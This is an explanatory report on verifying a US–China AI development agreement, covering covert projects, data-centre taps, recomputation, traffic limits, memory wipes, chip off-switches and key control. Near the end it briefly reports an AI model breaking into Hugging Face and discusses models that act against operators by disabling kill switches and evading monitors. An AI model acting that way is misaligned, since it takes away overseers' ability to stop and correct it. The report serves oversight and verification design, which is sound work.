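Leaked research is a more immediate problem, and Plan A deliberately causes much of the leakage. A covert project that can read everyone else's published methods only has to take the last few steps that the rules forbid, so the 14 years in the square-root example could be a large overestimate. One of the plan's authors estimates that 38 per cent of all progress in capabilities would reach covert projects if companies published their research in full. The figure falls to 24 per cent if only selected auditors see the research and pass on what matters for safety, and to 7 per cent under strict secrecy. These are rough guesses, but they imply that publishing everything would help a hidden project about five times as much as strict secrecy would.

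Distributed training weakens the argument less. It gives a covert project no additional compute, and slow connections between sites usually waste some of the compute it has. But it allows smaller sites to contribute. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The same Plan A author puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 per cent. That is high for a danger the plan is supposed to contain, though the author considers it less likely than a breakdown of the agreement itself. Inspectors gain some advantage if a covert project takes a long time. A ten-year project would need electricity, spare parts and silence from its staff throughout, and the authors expect detection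 methods to improve in the meantime.

A government may be able to run a covert project on its declared chips, without hiding any. If declared data centres held 40 million H100-equivalents, 1 per cent of their working time would equal 400,000 H100s running continuously, twice as many as the median covert project could divert. Inspectors could not detect this by counting chips, because every chip would be in its recorded location.

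## Can rivals tell what the chips are doing without learning each other's secrets?

After counting the chips in a data centre, inspectors still have to find out what those chips compute. Suppose an agreement lets a large declared site in China run approved models for customers but not train new ones. American inspectors would want evidence that the operator is complying. The operator would want to protect its model weights, its methods and its customers' conversations, and Beijing would suspect that any American device in the building was there to steal them. American companies would have the same worries about Chinese inspectors.

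The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring system for this situation. It assumes that each government may be colluding with all its companies, that both governments have extremely capable hackers, and that neither trusts chips made by the other. Engineers could fit the system to existing data centres.

### Checking one data centre

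1. Optical splitters copy the traffic on every cable between the chips and the outside world. A simple device called a network tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the inspectors and nothing else. The operator recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't smuggling anything out.
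3. The operator stores the original traffic and keeps a log of what each stretch of it was, such as a model's answer to a customer. The hashes commit the operator to this record, because altered traffic would no longer match them.
4. The inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching traffic into a sealed computer room on the site, along with details of the model and software that produced it.
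5. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes and run the job again. If the log lists an answer from an approved model, the same model must give the same answer to the same request.
6. Software checks whether the job was allowed, and the room releases a very short result. For a clean sample, this might just be the list of hashes it checked.

The fifth step would be simpler if both sides could trust the same computers, but the draft treats this as nearly impossible. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. So each government, and preferably a third party, would put its own computers in the sealed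 room. All the computers would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if they all produced it. Both sides would need to trust only simple optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass fibre, which inspectors can take apart.

Rerunning a large model quickly takes AI chips too complex for anyone to vouch for. The draft's solution is to give such a chip the customer's request but not the answer in the operator's log, so a sabotaged chip can't simply repeat that answer. A small trusted computer then compares the chip's answer with the logged one.

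Even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly. Chips round off their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The operator therefore has to record details such as the type of chip and the number of requests it processed together.

If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model, or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the computers in the sealed room produce different results. The governments would need to settle in advance how to tell a fault from cheating, since treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

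### How many samples are enough?

Suppose that a fraction f of the site's recorded work breaks the rules, and that inspectors recheck n random samples. Each sample has a probability of 1 − f of being clean, so the chance of catching at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1 per cent of the work is illegal and inspectors recheck 1,000 samples a day, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a violation on the first day, 95 per cent within three days and 99.9 per cent within a week. These odds don't depend on the total number of jobs, so a site ten times larger needs no more samples. If a covert project used 1 per cent of the declared computing time, 300 samples would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

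These numbers hold only if inspectors choose samples in proportion to computing time, the operator can't predict the choice, and a recheck always detects a violation. If rechecks detect only half of the violations, inspectors need about twice as many samples. Very rare violations are also hard to catch. If one part in a million of the work is illegal, 1,000 samples a day give only a 31 per cent chance of finding any of it within a year. That hardly matters for training, which takes a lot of computation, but it would matter if the agreement also banned certain uses of approved models, because a single answer could then be a serious violation.

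The formula also assumes that all the work is in the record. Inspectors can't sample a job if its results never passed through a tap, whether someone carried them out on a disk or sent them through a hidden radio transmitter. The draft therefore relies on guards, cameras and sensors as well as cryptography. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that inspectors can tolerate small leaks, because a few kilobits per second is too slow to synchronize a large training run. At one kilobit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

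Ordinary computer security staff have to stop every attack. The inspectors have an advantage over them because a government that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being noticed every time it cheats. But the government can practise on a copy of the equipment first, so the inspectors can't count on its early attempts being clumsy.

### Limiting the links between chips

A cruder method restricts the amount of traffic without inspecting its content. In large training runs, many copies of a model learn from different data, and the chips must keep combining the resulting changes to the weights. Copies that serve customers can work separately. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would require each group of chips to exchange very roughly 100 gigabytes per second, while a group of 72 chips serving customers would need about 1.4 megabytes per second.

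These estimates come from *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project that MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised. They built a small prototype by joining two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, over a 100-gigabit link. Software on each machine recorded the traffic every 15 seconds while they ran different jobs.

| Job | Traffic between the machines |
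|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |

A threshold of 1 megabyte per second of network traffic separated training from inference, except when a machine first loaded a model. In the low-communication run, which was meant to evade this threshold, two machines each trained alone for 500 steps before combining their results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts of traffic were still easy to spot.

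Detecting this kind of training is easier than preventing it. If the link physically couldn't carry more than 1 megabyte per second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take almost four months to transfer, compared with about an hour and a half without a limit. But the low-communication method's 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours, so the limit would slow a developer who used that method by a factor of roughly 20, at least in this small test. Better methods could reduce that further, and the results may differ on a real cluster with thousands of chips and much larger models.

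The prototype doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, who controls both the machines and the software that reports on them. Inspectors would need a separate device on each cable, or could require the operator to remove the fast cables. Such limits reveal very little about the models or the customers. But inspectors can't use them to tell an approved model from a forbidden one, and they don't stop small training runs inside a single group of chips.

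### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for any check meant to allow inference but not training. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust its weights based on how well it did. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could therefore run the attempts on its declared chips and calculate the weight changes on a small hidden stock of chips. The essay assumes the hidden stock is 5 per cent of the developer's compute, close to the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a Chinese covert project.

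The essay's author would be confident that checks substantially slowed training if they met any one of these thresholds:

- Inspectors account for more than 95 per cent of the site's computation. The developer could then gain little from the remainder, because its hidden chips already provide about as much.
- The operator erases the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secretly updated model never finishes loading. At 100 kilobytes per second, even a small 3-gigabyte model takes about eight hours to load.
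- Recomputation is accurate enough that less than 0.01 per cent of the site's output could carry hidden data. Prototypes allowed about 1 per cent, so they would have to improve a hundredfold.

The author knew of no prototype that had met any of these thresholds, although a later note on the essay calls them feasible at short notice. Developers would probably need at least a year to invent training methods that got around the checks. But if AI systems were already doing the research very quickly, the author sees no fundamental reason why the checks would slow it at all. This is an important weakness because the agreement is supposed to prevent an intelligence explosion, so the checks would need to be running before one began.

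Accounting for 95 per cent of the computation is difficult because chips rarely work at full capacity. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs, estimate how much computing the whole log should have taken, and compare that with the site's capacity or its power consumption. But they would also have to know how much of the apparently idle capacity was really idle.

Erasing memory is easier to verify. Inspectors send the operator a starting number, and the machines use it to calculate enough random-looking data to fill their memory. The inspectors then ask what is stored at random locations and give the operator too little time to recalculate the answers. Correct answers show that the data fill the memory, which leaves almost no room for a hidden model.

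Erasing memory this way is slow in practice. The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design measured the speed of the calculations on Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to a newer GB200 system. samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes* that erasing one tray of these chips would take about 43 minutes without its disks and roughly 24 hours with them. The disks are the bottleneck, and one test drive that was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160.

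Erasing the memory takes 43 minutes, so it can't be done every few minutes, but doing it less often might be enough. Erasing it every eight hours would take up about 9 per cent of the site's working time and would remove a 3-gigabyte model at about the time it finished loading. The operator would have to keep disks out of the trays, and the limit on incoming traffic would have to be stricter than the MIRI prototype's 1 megabyte per second, at which the same model would load in 50 minutes.

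### Chips that report on themselves, and people who talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses network taps, another uses sensors that measure things like power consumption, and a third uses security features inside the chips, which could keep a signed record of the programs each chip ran. That record could reveal more than any external device, and data centres already use some versions of these features to protect customers' data. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust a record signed by an American chip, and the operator might have to replace older chips that aren't secure enough.

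The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. These methods need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. They are most useful against large, long-running violations. An inspector who interviews engineers may also learn a lot unrelated to compliance.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could eventually replace the sealed computer room. They would let an operator prove that a certain model produced a certain answer without revealing the model's weights. The technique is still slow. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens, or fragments of text, through a model with 13 billion weights. That might be tolerable, since inspectors need proofs only for their random samples. However, most current versions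 require the operator to reveal the model's architecture, which it may especially want to keep secret.

### What is ready, and what would it cost?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion is fairly robust, because the paper assumed that developers would learn to train models across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly. Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that month. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expected that states could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) was more optimistic, and listed the split between training and inference among the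 things that states could verify "today or in the near future".

By 2026 engineers were building parts of the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design in which processors from both sides would check the hashes that taps produce. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing has set up H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including the failures.

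| Method | State of development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable now | Staff may be loyal, frightened or ignorant |
| Limits on links between chips | Prototype on four chips | The operator can falsify software reports |
| Taps at the edge of a site | Similar devices already monitor stock exchanges and telephone networks | Nobody has shown that they can withstand a hostile state |
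| Recomputation | Pilot on one rack | Exact reruns, and a sealed room that both sides accept |
| Memory erasure | Early experiments | Speed, especially with disks |
| Taps inside a training cluster | Research | Enormous volumes of traffic |
| Security features in chips | Commercial versions exist | Rivals don't trust each other's suppliers |

The taps themselves should be cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the upfront cost of monitoring the links between a data centre and the outside world is less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost. For the $35.8 billion site in Memphis, that would be under $3.6 million. The estimate assumes that the site's total outside traffic is at most about a hundred times what its customers' requests and answers need, and nobody has published good measurements of that traffic. It also excludes the cost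 of the sealed room, the guards, the spare computing power for reruns and any slowdown.

The working draft suggests that governments and companies would accept a total cost below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. If the hardware made up the whole cost of the Memphis site, 1 per cent would be about $360 million, which would easily cover equipment more expensive than taps. The cost of the machines is therefore unlikely to prevent an agreement. Preparation is a more serious constraint, because an untested system could fail at thousands of sites at once.

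In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya calls the field tiny and short of money and talent, and describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people largely agreed on what to build first. The participants found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. China would probably want to help design equipment it was supposed to trust, so this gap could add years to the timetable even if American prototypes work well.

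### Monitoring research

At a site that only runs approved models, a yes-or-no answer is enough for inspectors, but it isn't enough for research. Plan A eventually allows new training runs in separate research data centres, and someone has to decide whether each new method is safe enough. An inspector can hardly judge a training method without understanding it well enough to describe it to colleagues at home.

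Algorithms are also much easier to steal than weights. The kilobit-per-second leak that would take 250 years to carry out a one-terabyte model could carry out a page of text in less than a minute. RAND estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A state that obtained three years of such improvements could do the same work with less than a twentieth of the chips.

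*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, compares three ways of handling this.

Plan A recommends total research transparency, in which companies would publish nearly everything except the model weights and some training data. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centres to run their own experiments. As one safeguard, the data centres would send out no more than about 1 megabyte per second, and everything sent would go into a public database. The cap alone offers limited protection, since someone could send out a one-terabyte model in 12 days. Inspectors would also have to spot weights disguised as other data.

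Filtered transparency puts the researchers and their computers behind a guarded boundary. American and Chinese auditors work inside and can examine everything, but they send out only reports that both sides have approved. Finished models may leave for the data centres that serve customers, and researchers may go home with whatever they remember.

Algorithmic security closes that gap by keeping the researchers and auditors inside and cutting off almost all communication. The two governments would receive little more than an occasional yes or no, so they would have to trust the auditors' judgement without seeing the evidence for it. That would be hard for states that don't trust each other's chips.

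| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals are the estimates mentioned earlier of how much progress would reach covert projects. The original table, by one of Plan A's authors, labels the figures of 67, 47 and 14 per cent as the share of algorithmic progress "defended". This must be a mistake, because it would make the most open arrangement the best at keeping secrets. The transparency plan, where the figures first appear, labels them as the share leaked.

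The arithmetic confirms this. The author attributes half of all progress to algorithms and data and half to training compute, whose benefits a thief could get by stealing the weights. For total research transparency, half of 67 per cent plus half of 10 per cent is 38.5 per cent, the published total. If 67 per cent were the share defended, the total would be 21.5 per cent, and algorithmic security would leak twice as much.

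The calculation also shows that almost all the leakage comes from algorithms. Protecting the weights perfectly would reduce total leakage under full transparency only from about 38 to 34 per cent. If algorithms and data accounted for 80 per cent of progress instead of half, the total would rise to about 56 per cent. The plan calls for better estimates from security experts.

### Is the openness worth the leaks?

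The plan accepts the leaks on the view that bad regulation is a greater worry than covert projects. If only officials and company staff can see the research, the officials must rely on the people they regulate for advice. Opening the research to everyone would let academics and rival companies point out mistakes, and a company trying to disguise a forbidden experiment couldn't predict who would examine its logs. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors could copy any improvement immediately.

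Planned Obsolescence supports this argument with an example from METR, which evaluates AI models. To write a report on the risks at several leading companies, METR had to prepare its questions in advance and justify each one. For months, only a few of its staff could see all the answers. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Outsiders with full access could follow up on things they hadn't thought to ask about.

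METR's experience is good evidence that questionnaires are inadequate, but it is weaker evidence about filtered transparency, where auditors would work inside the projects and could look wherever they liked. According to the plan, though, a fairly small group of people would still have to find every flaw in an argument that a model is safe. Full publicity also has a drawback here, because companies may avoid research that could make their models look dangerous if they can't keep the results private. Planned Obsolescence itself expects that governments will probably have to settle for third-party audits.

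Governments that begin with filtered transparency can publish more later, but they can't take back an algorithm that a covert project has already copied. This favours starting with auditors, particularly while inspectors are still unsure how many chips are missing. The advantage is limited, though, because by the plan's estimate nearly half of the algorithmic progress would get out anyway.

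## Could a rival hold an off-switch for the chips?

If inspectors caught an American data centre training a forbidden model and Washington wouldn't intervene, Beijing couldn't rely on a remote stop order to switch off the chips. The American operator controls the cables that would carry the order and could block it, and chips in a shielded building with no outside connection would never receive it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires and must be regularly renewed. If the operator cuts the connection, the chip can't receive a new permission and stops working when the current one expires.

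Plan A's chip switches would work this way. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the permissions as encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country.

### From signature to expiry

A continue message depends on a digital signature. China would keep a secret number, called a private key, and every American chip would contain a matching public key. The chip can use the public key to check that China signed a message, but nobody can use it to forge China's signature. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the exchange in roughly these steps:

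1. The chip generates a long random number, called a nonce, and the operator passes it to China.
2. If China wants the chip to continue, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature and the nonce. If both are correct, it adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

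The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old licence, because each licence fits only one request. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an operator can't store a licensed chip and use its allowance a year later. But Petrie's design counts operations rather than hours, so a chip left on but idle keeps its allowance.

A chip could slow down instead of stopping completely when its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licences to temporary passwords and says that when one expires, the chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favours slowing chips down because a complete shutdown also disrupts harmless work on the same system. Petrie and his co-authors suggest always allowing certain uses, such as running approved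 models or working in small clusters. A mistake in those exceptions would be hard to correct later, because nobody could force an owner to install the correction.

Slowing chips may not be enough to achieve compute destruction. One RAND scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would still leave the open projects in Plan A's scenario with about a million H100-equivalents, twice as many as the scenario's covert project.

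### Thousands of switches in each chip

The owner of a chip with a single switch would have to defeat only one circuit, so Petrie proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into every chip. Each block checks its own licences and controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip. If a few blocks halt, the chip gives wrong results, so the owner would have to get past most of the blocks in every chip without damaging the circuits around them.

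A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The blocks could still make the chip harder to lay out, and a faulty block could stop a chip that had permission to run.

The design is still only a proposal. Engineers have developed compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, but Petrie reports no prototype of a complete block and no simulation of a chip containing such blocks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes off-switches of this kind as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

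Petrie considers several broad classes of failure:

- The design may contain a mistake, such as leaving part of the chip without a switch.
- Someone with physical access may interfere with the circuits or extract secrets from them.
- A designer or manufacturer may add a backdoor.
- New mathematics or quantum computers may break the cryptography.
- Outside the chip, someone may steal the signing keys, destroy them or cut the connection that carries the licences.

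The proposed defence against many of these is to give each chip several types of block with different cryptography, including some with none, so that one discovery wouldn't unlock everything. Inspectors could also take sample chips apart to look for changes to the design.

The main adversary in Petrie's analysis is a secret non-state project with about a billion dollars to spend. Petrie calls "ambitious" the harder case of a government that openly tries to unlock its own chips and may have helped design or make them. But that would be the normal case in an agreement between the United States and China. The design therefore offers better protection against smugglers and thieves than against a government leaving the agreement.

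### Other places to put a switch

New hardware takes a long time to spread. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding security hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years and that older chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The second figure depends on rapid growth in computing power. If the total stock doubles every ten months, the older chips make up about a tenth of it after 2.7 years and a twenty-fifth after 3.9. If growth slows, they remain a significant share for longer.

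Plan A needs switches only in chips built after the deal, so it doesn't have to wait for older chips to become obsolete. But if the redesign takes two years and the world's stock of compute keeps tripling annually, as it did in 2025, eight-ninths of the stock at the end of those two years will be in chips built after the deal without switches. Governments would have to delay new data centres until the redesigned chips were ready or use a different switch in the meantime.

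The quickest way to add an off-switch to existing chips is probably to update their firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's basic functions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes an update that would make a chip stop working when its licence ran out. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment about a year. In this design, each licence carries a serial number rather than a nonce, so an operator could stockpile unused licences unless the regulator demanded proof that the chip had used the earlier ones.

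Whoever controls the manufacturer's private key can also remove the licence check, because the chip accepts any firmware signed with that key. Washington could get out of the agreement by ordering Nvidia to do this for American data centres. Firmware licences could therefore restrain Nvidia chips much better in China than in the United States, and the reverse would be true of Huawei's chips. Putting Nvidia's key under joint control would solve this, but would give Beijing a say over every security update that American AI companies install.

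Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, offer more control. A second chip, called a guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds them both. The processor can check everything that goes in or out, so it could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. This self-destruct mechanism is separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A rival would still switch off the chip from a distance by withholding a licence.

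Engineers might be able to add some versions to existing machines, for example by replacing the network card that connects an AI chip to other computers. But added parts are easier to separate from the chip. Petrie and his co-authors expect that very high physical security could take several years to achieve. Ansari points out that one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but that the guarantee processor becomes a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip down.

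Rivals could avoid trusting a single manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that locks unless both processors produce the same output. Each bloc could also supply its own enclosure, one inside the other. They suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent. A fault in either processor could also stop the chip.

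The simplest switch would cut a building's power or network connection. It would work with any chip, and the rival wouldn't have to trust the chip's manufacturer. But the building's owner could restore the connection, so inspectors would have to guard the switch. If the agreement collapsed, the owner's government would probably expel those inspectors just when the rival needed them.

| Switch | Can existing chips use it? | Whom must the rival trust? | Time to deploy |
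|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded security blocks | No | The chip's designer and factory | One to four years to reach new chips |
| FlexHEGs | Some versions | The makers of the processor and enclosure, though each side could supply its own | Several years for high security, less for weaker versions |
| Firmware licences | Yes, if they have the right security features | The manufacturer that signs the firmware | About a year |
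| Power or network switch | Yes | Whoever installs and guards the switch | Probably the shortest, because the parts already exist |

Petrie suggests using the same licences for firmware and for later hardware. Governments could then start with the weaker firmware switch and work out the approval process while engineers developed the stronger hardware switch.

### How long should a permission last?

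If each permission lasts 30 days, a data centre can lose contact with the rival for up to 30 days and keep working. But a government planning to break the agreement can wait until its chips have just renewed their permission, then run them for another 30 days whatever the rival does. A one-hour permission reduces that to an hour, but then an hour-long network failure shuts down the whole site.

The rival also needs time to notice a violation and decide what to do. The table below assumes that this takes two days.

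| Length of permission | Longest outage a chip can survive | Longest a defector can run | Time to leak one terabyte through renewal requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 days and 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 1 day | 3 days | Nearly 3 years |
| 7 days | 7 days | 9 days | 19 years |
| 30 days | 30 days | 32 days | 82 years |

The last column reflects a security problem with frequent renewals. Each chip has to send the rival a set of random-looking numbers, and compromised hardware could hide stolen data in them. Petrie estimates that each set is about 10 kilobytes, so 100,000 chips would send a gigabyte at every renewal. The table gives the worst case, in which every chip is compromised and all of its numbers carry stolen data. An algorithm would be much smaller than a terabyte, so even monthly renewals might leak one.

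On these assumptions, a one-day permission looks like a reasonable compromise. Shortening the permission from 30 days to one gives a defector 29 fewer days. Shortening it again to an hour removes only another 23 hours, but the site then depends on 24 times as many renewals. Petrie also favours licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site.

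Operators could also stagger the renewals. If one-thirtieth of the chips renewed each day, a defector with 30-day permissions would lose one-thirtieth of its chips daily once the rival stopped signing. It would get about 15 days' worth of its full computing power instead of 30, and it couldn't get more by timing its defection. Regulators would have to limit how much allowance a chip can store, or the operator could renew early and build up a reserve.

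The right length for a permission would change as the world built more compute. Forethought, using the AI Futures Project's estimates, calculates that an intelligence explosion would run about 25 times faster in 2033 than at the start of the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040, so one that would originally have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By 2033, a defector with a 30-day permission could finish before its chips stopped. By 2040, even a one-hour permission would expire too late if the rival needed two days to detect the violation, so shorter permissions would help only if detection also got faster.

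### Who should hold the keys?

Plan A's simplest rule gives one government the key to the other's chips. China could then stop American chips without anyone's consent, as compute destruction requires, but it could also threaten to stop them in an unrelated dispute. A thief who stole China's key could keep American chips running indefinitely, and a fire or attack that destroyed every copy of the key would disable them permanently.

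Sharing control among several governments reduces some of these dangers and increases others. If a chip needs signatures from k of its n key-holders to continue, then n − k + 1 refusals will stop it. Suppose that the United States, China and a third party each hold a key, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing a renewal by accident:

| Signatures needed to continue | Refusals needed to stop | Chance of an accidental shutdown | Failure it invites |
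|---|---|---|---|
| All three | One | 3 per cent | One government can hold everyone's chips hostage |
| Any two | Two | 0.03 per cent | A defector needs only one ally to keep running |
| Any one | Three | 0.0001 per cent | A defector can sign for its own chips |

Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This requirement would protect states from one another but weaken Plan A's deterrent. Under the two-signature rule, China would have to persuade the third party to help it shut down American data centres, perhaps within hours, while the United States pressed that same government to keep signing.

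Adding the United States as a second key-holder for its own chips would change very little, because it could always provide its own signature and the outcome would still depend on China's.

Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures to change an agreement than to extend it. In their basic scheme, all the major states would have to sign any new rules, which would expire after perhaps one to three months. If the states couldn't agree on a replacement, a smaller number of signatures, possibly just one, would extend the old rules. This would stop a single government from shutting everything down by refusing to negotiate.

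But it would also let a government cheat by publicly signing stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips report which rules they are running, though a government could claim that any chips that didn't report had been lost in transit. Another remedy would keep each state's signing key inside a device that won't issue two conflicting permissions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research. Ansari classifies shared control of training runs as "speculative", with no prototype and no settled way to handle a key-holder who doesn't respond.

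### What if only one side's switch fails?

An off-switch becomes dangerous if one government has secretly disabled the switches in its own chips. That government could start a forbidden project and refuse to sign for its rival's chips, leaving the rival with only older compute. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo acknowledged that states might worry about hacks and backdoors, which is why Plan A also has a physical alternative.

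Aarne and Petrie's simple model shows why a hidden failure matters. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. If a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to defect otherwise wins with probability p, then defecting is worth:

1.5 × 0.9 × p

This exceeds 1 when p is above about 0.74. If the other side can detect cheating and respond quickly, p may be close to 0.5, and defecting is worth only about 0.68. But if the defector's chips keep running while the rival's stop, p might be 0.9, and defecting is worth about 1.2. These values are illustrative, and in the model defeat by a rival is no better than human extinction. The model still supports their conclusion that an agreement with monitoring alone may be more stable than one that chips enforce automatically, because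 a state that detects cheating can respond at once with all its own chips. For Plan A, the drawback of monitoring alone is that after a defection both sides would race with everything they had built since the deal.

Each government could regularly refuse to renew a few randomly chosen chips and check that they stopped. This would help, but a competent cheat would make sure that altered chips still shut down during tests, so inspectors would also need to take some chips apart. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive testing of about one finished device in a thousand, with detailed imaging of some of them. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, rising to more than 99 per cent for 5,000. Sampling at the factory can't catch changes that an owner makes later, so inspectors would have to sample chips in working data centres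 as well.

### Switches that the operator controls

AI companies are already building off-switches for their own use. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its model broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a procedure in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, which they must pause unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, presents a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It covers all the company's research inference, including models' attempts at tasks during training. If Control Room fails, the output also stops, much as a chip stops when its continue messages no longer arrive.

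OpenAI can stop work faster and more precisely with Control Room than a rival could with licences. OpenAI knows what each job is and can stop one without affecting the others, while a rival who withholds a licence stops the whole chip, and only when the current licence expires. But Control Room works only if OpenAI chooses to use it, so it would give China no way to intervene if the company or the US government decided to continue a dangerous project.

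The two kinds of switch also protect against different adversaries. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* criticises existing proposals for chip controls because they focus on people who shouldn't have the chips rather than on an AI model that acts against its own operator. Such a model may be able to disable a company's software switch, and Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A rival-held key would provide some protection against such a model too. A model that took over OpenAI's computers might disable Control Room, but to keep the chips running after their permissions expired, it would also have to defeat the chips' off-switches, steal the key or persuade someone in Beijing to sign new ones.

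## Could data centres be built where a rival can reach them?

A government that distrusts switches inside chips could insist that its rival build data centres where its own army can reach them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo calls this the "very blunt, dumb approach" but says it is harder to fool. Soldiers could still enter the building even if a hidden backdoor kept the chips running without permission.

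Building data centres far from cities, as proposed under MAIM, is a mild version of the idea, but those sites would still be in their owner's territory. To attack them, a rival would have to fire missiles into a nuclear-armed country, and the owner could surround the sites with air defences.

Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres after the deal in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each country would own its sites but would have little chance of holding them against its rival. Kokotajlo suggests combining foreign sites with continue messages, partly because people disagree about which would be harder to win support for. Some think Americans would never build in Mongolia, and others think politicians would never trust a technical mechanism.

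### What would happen if the deal failed

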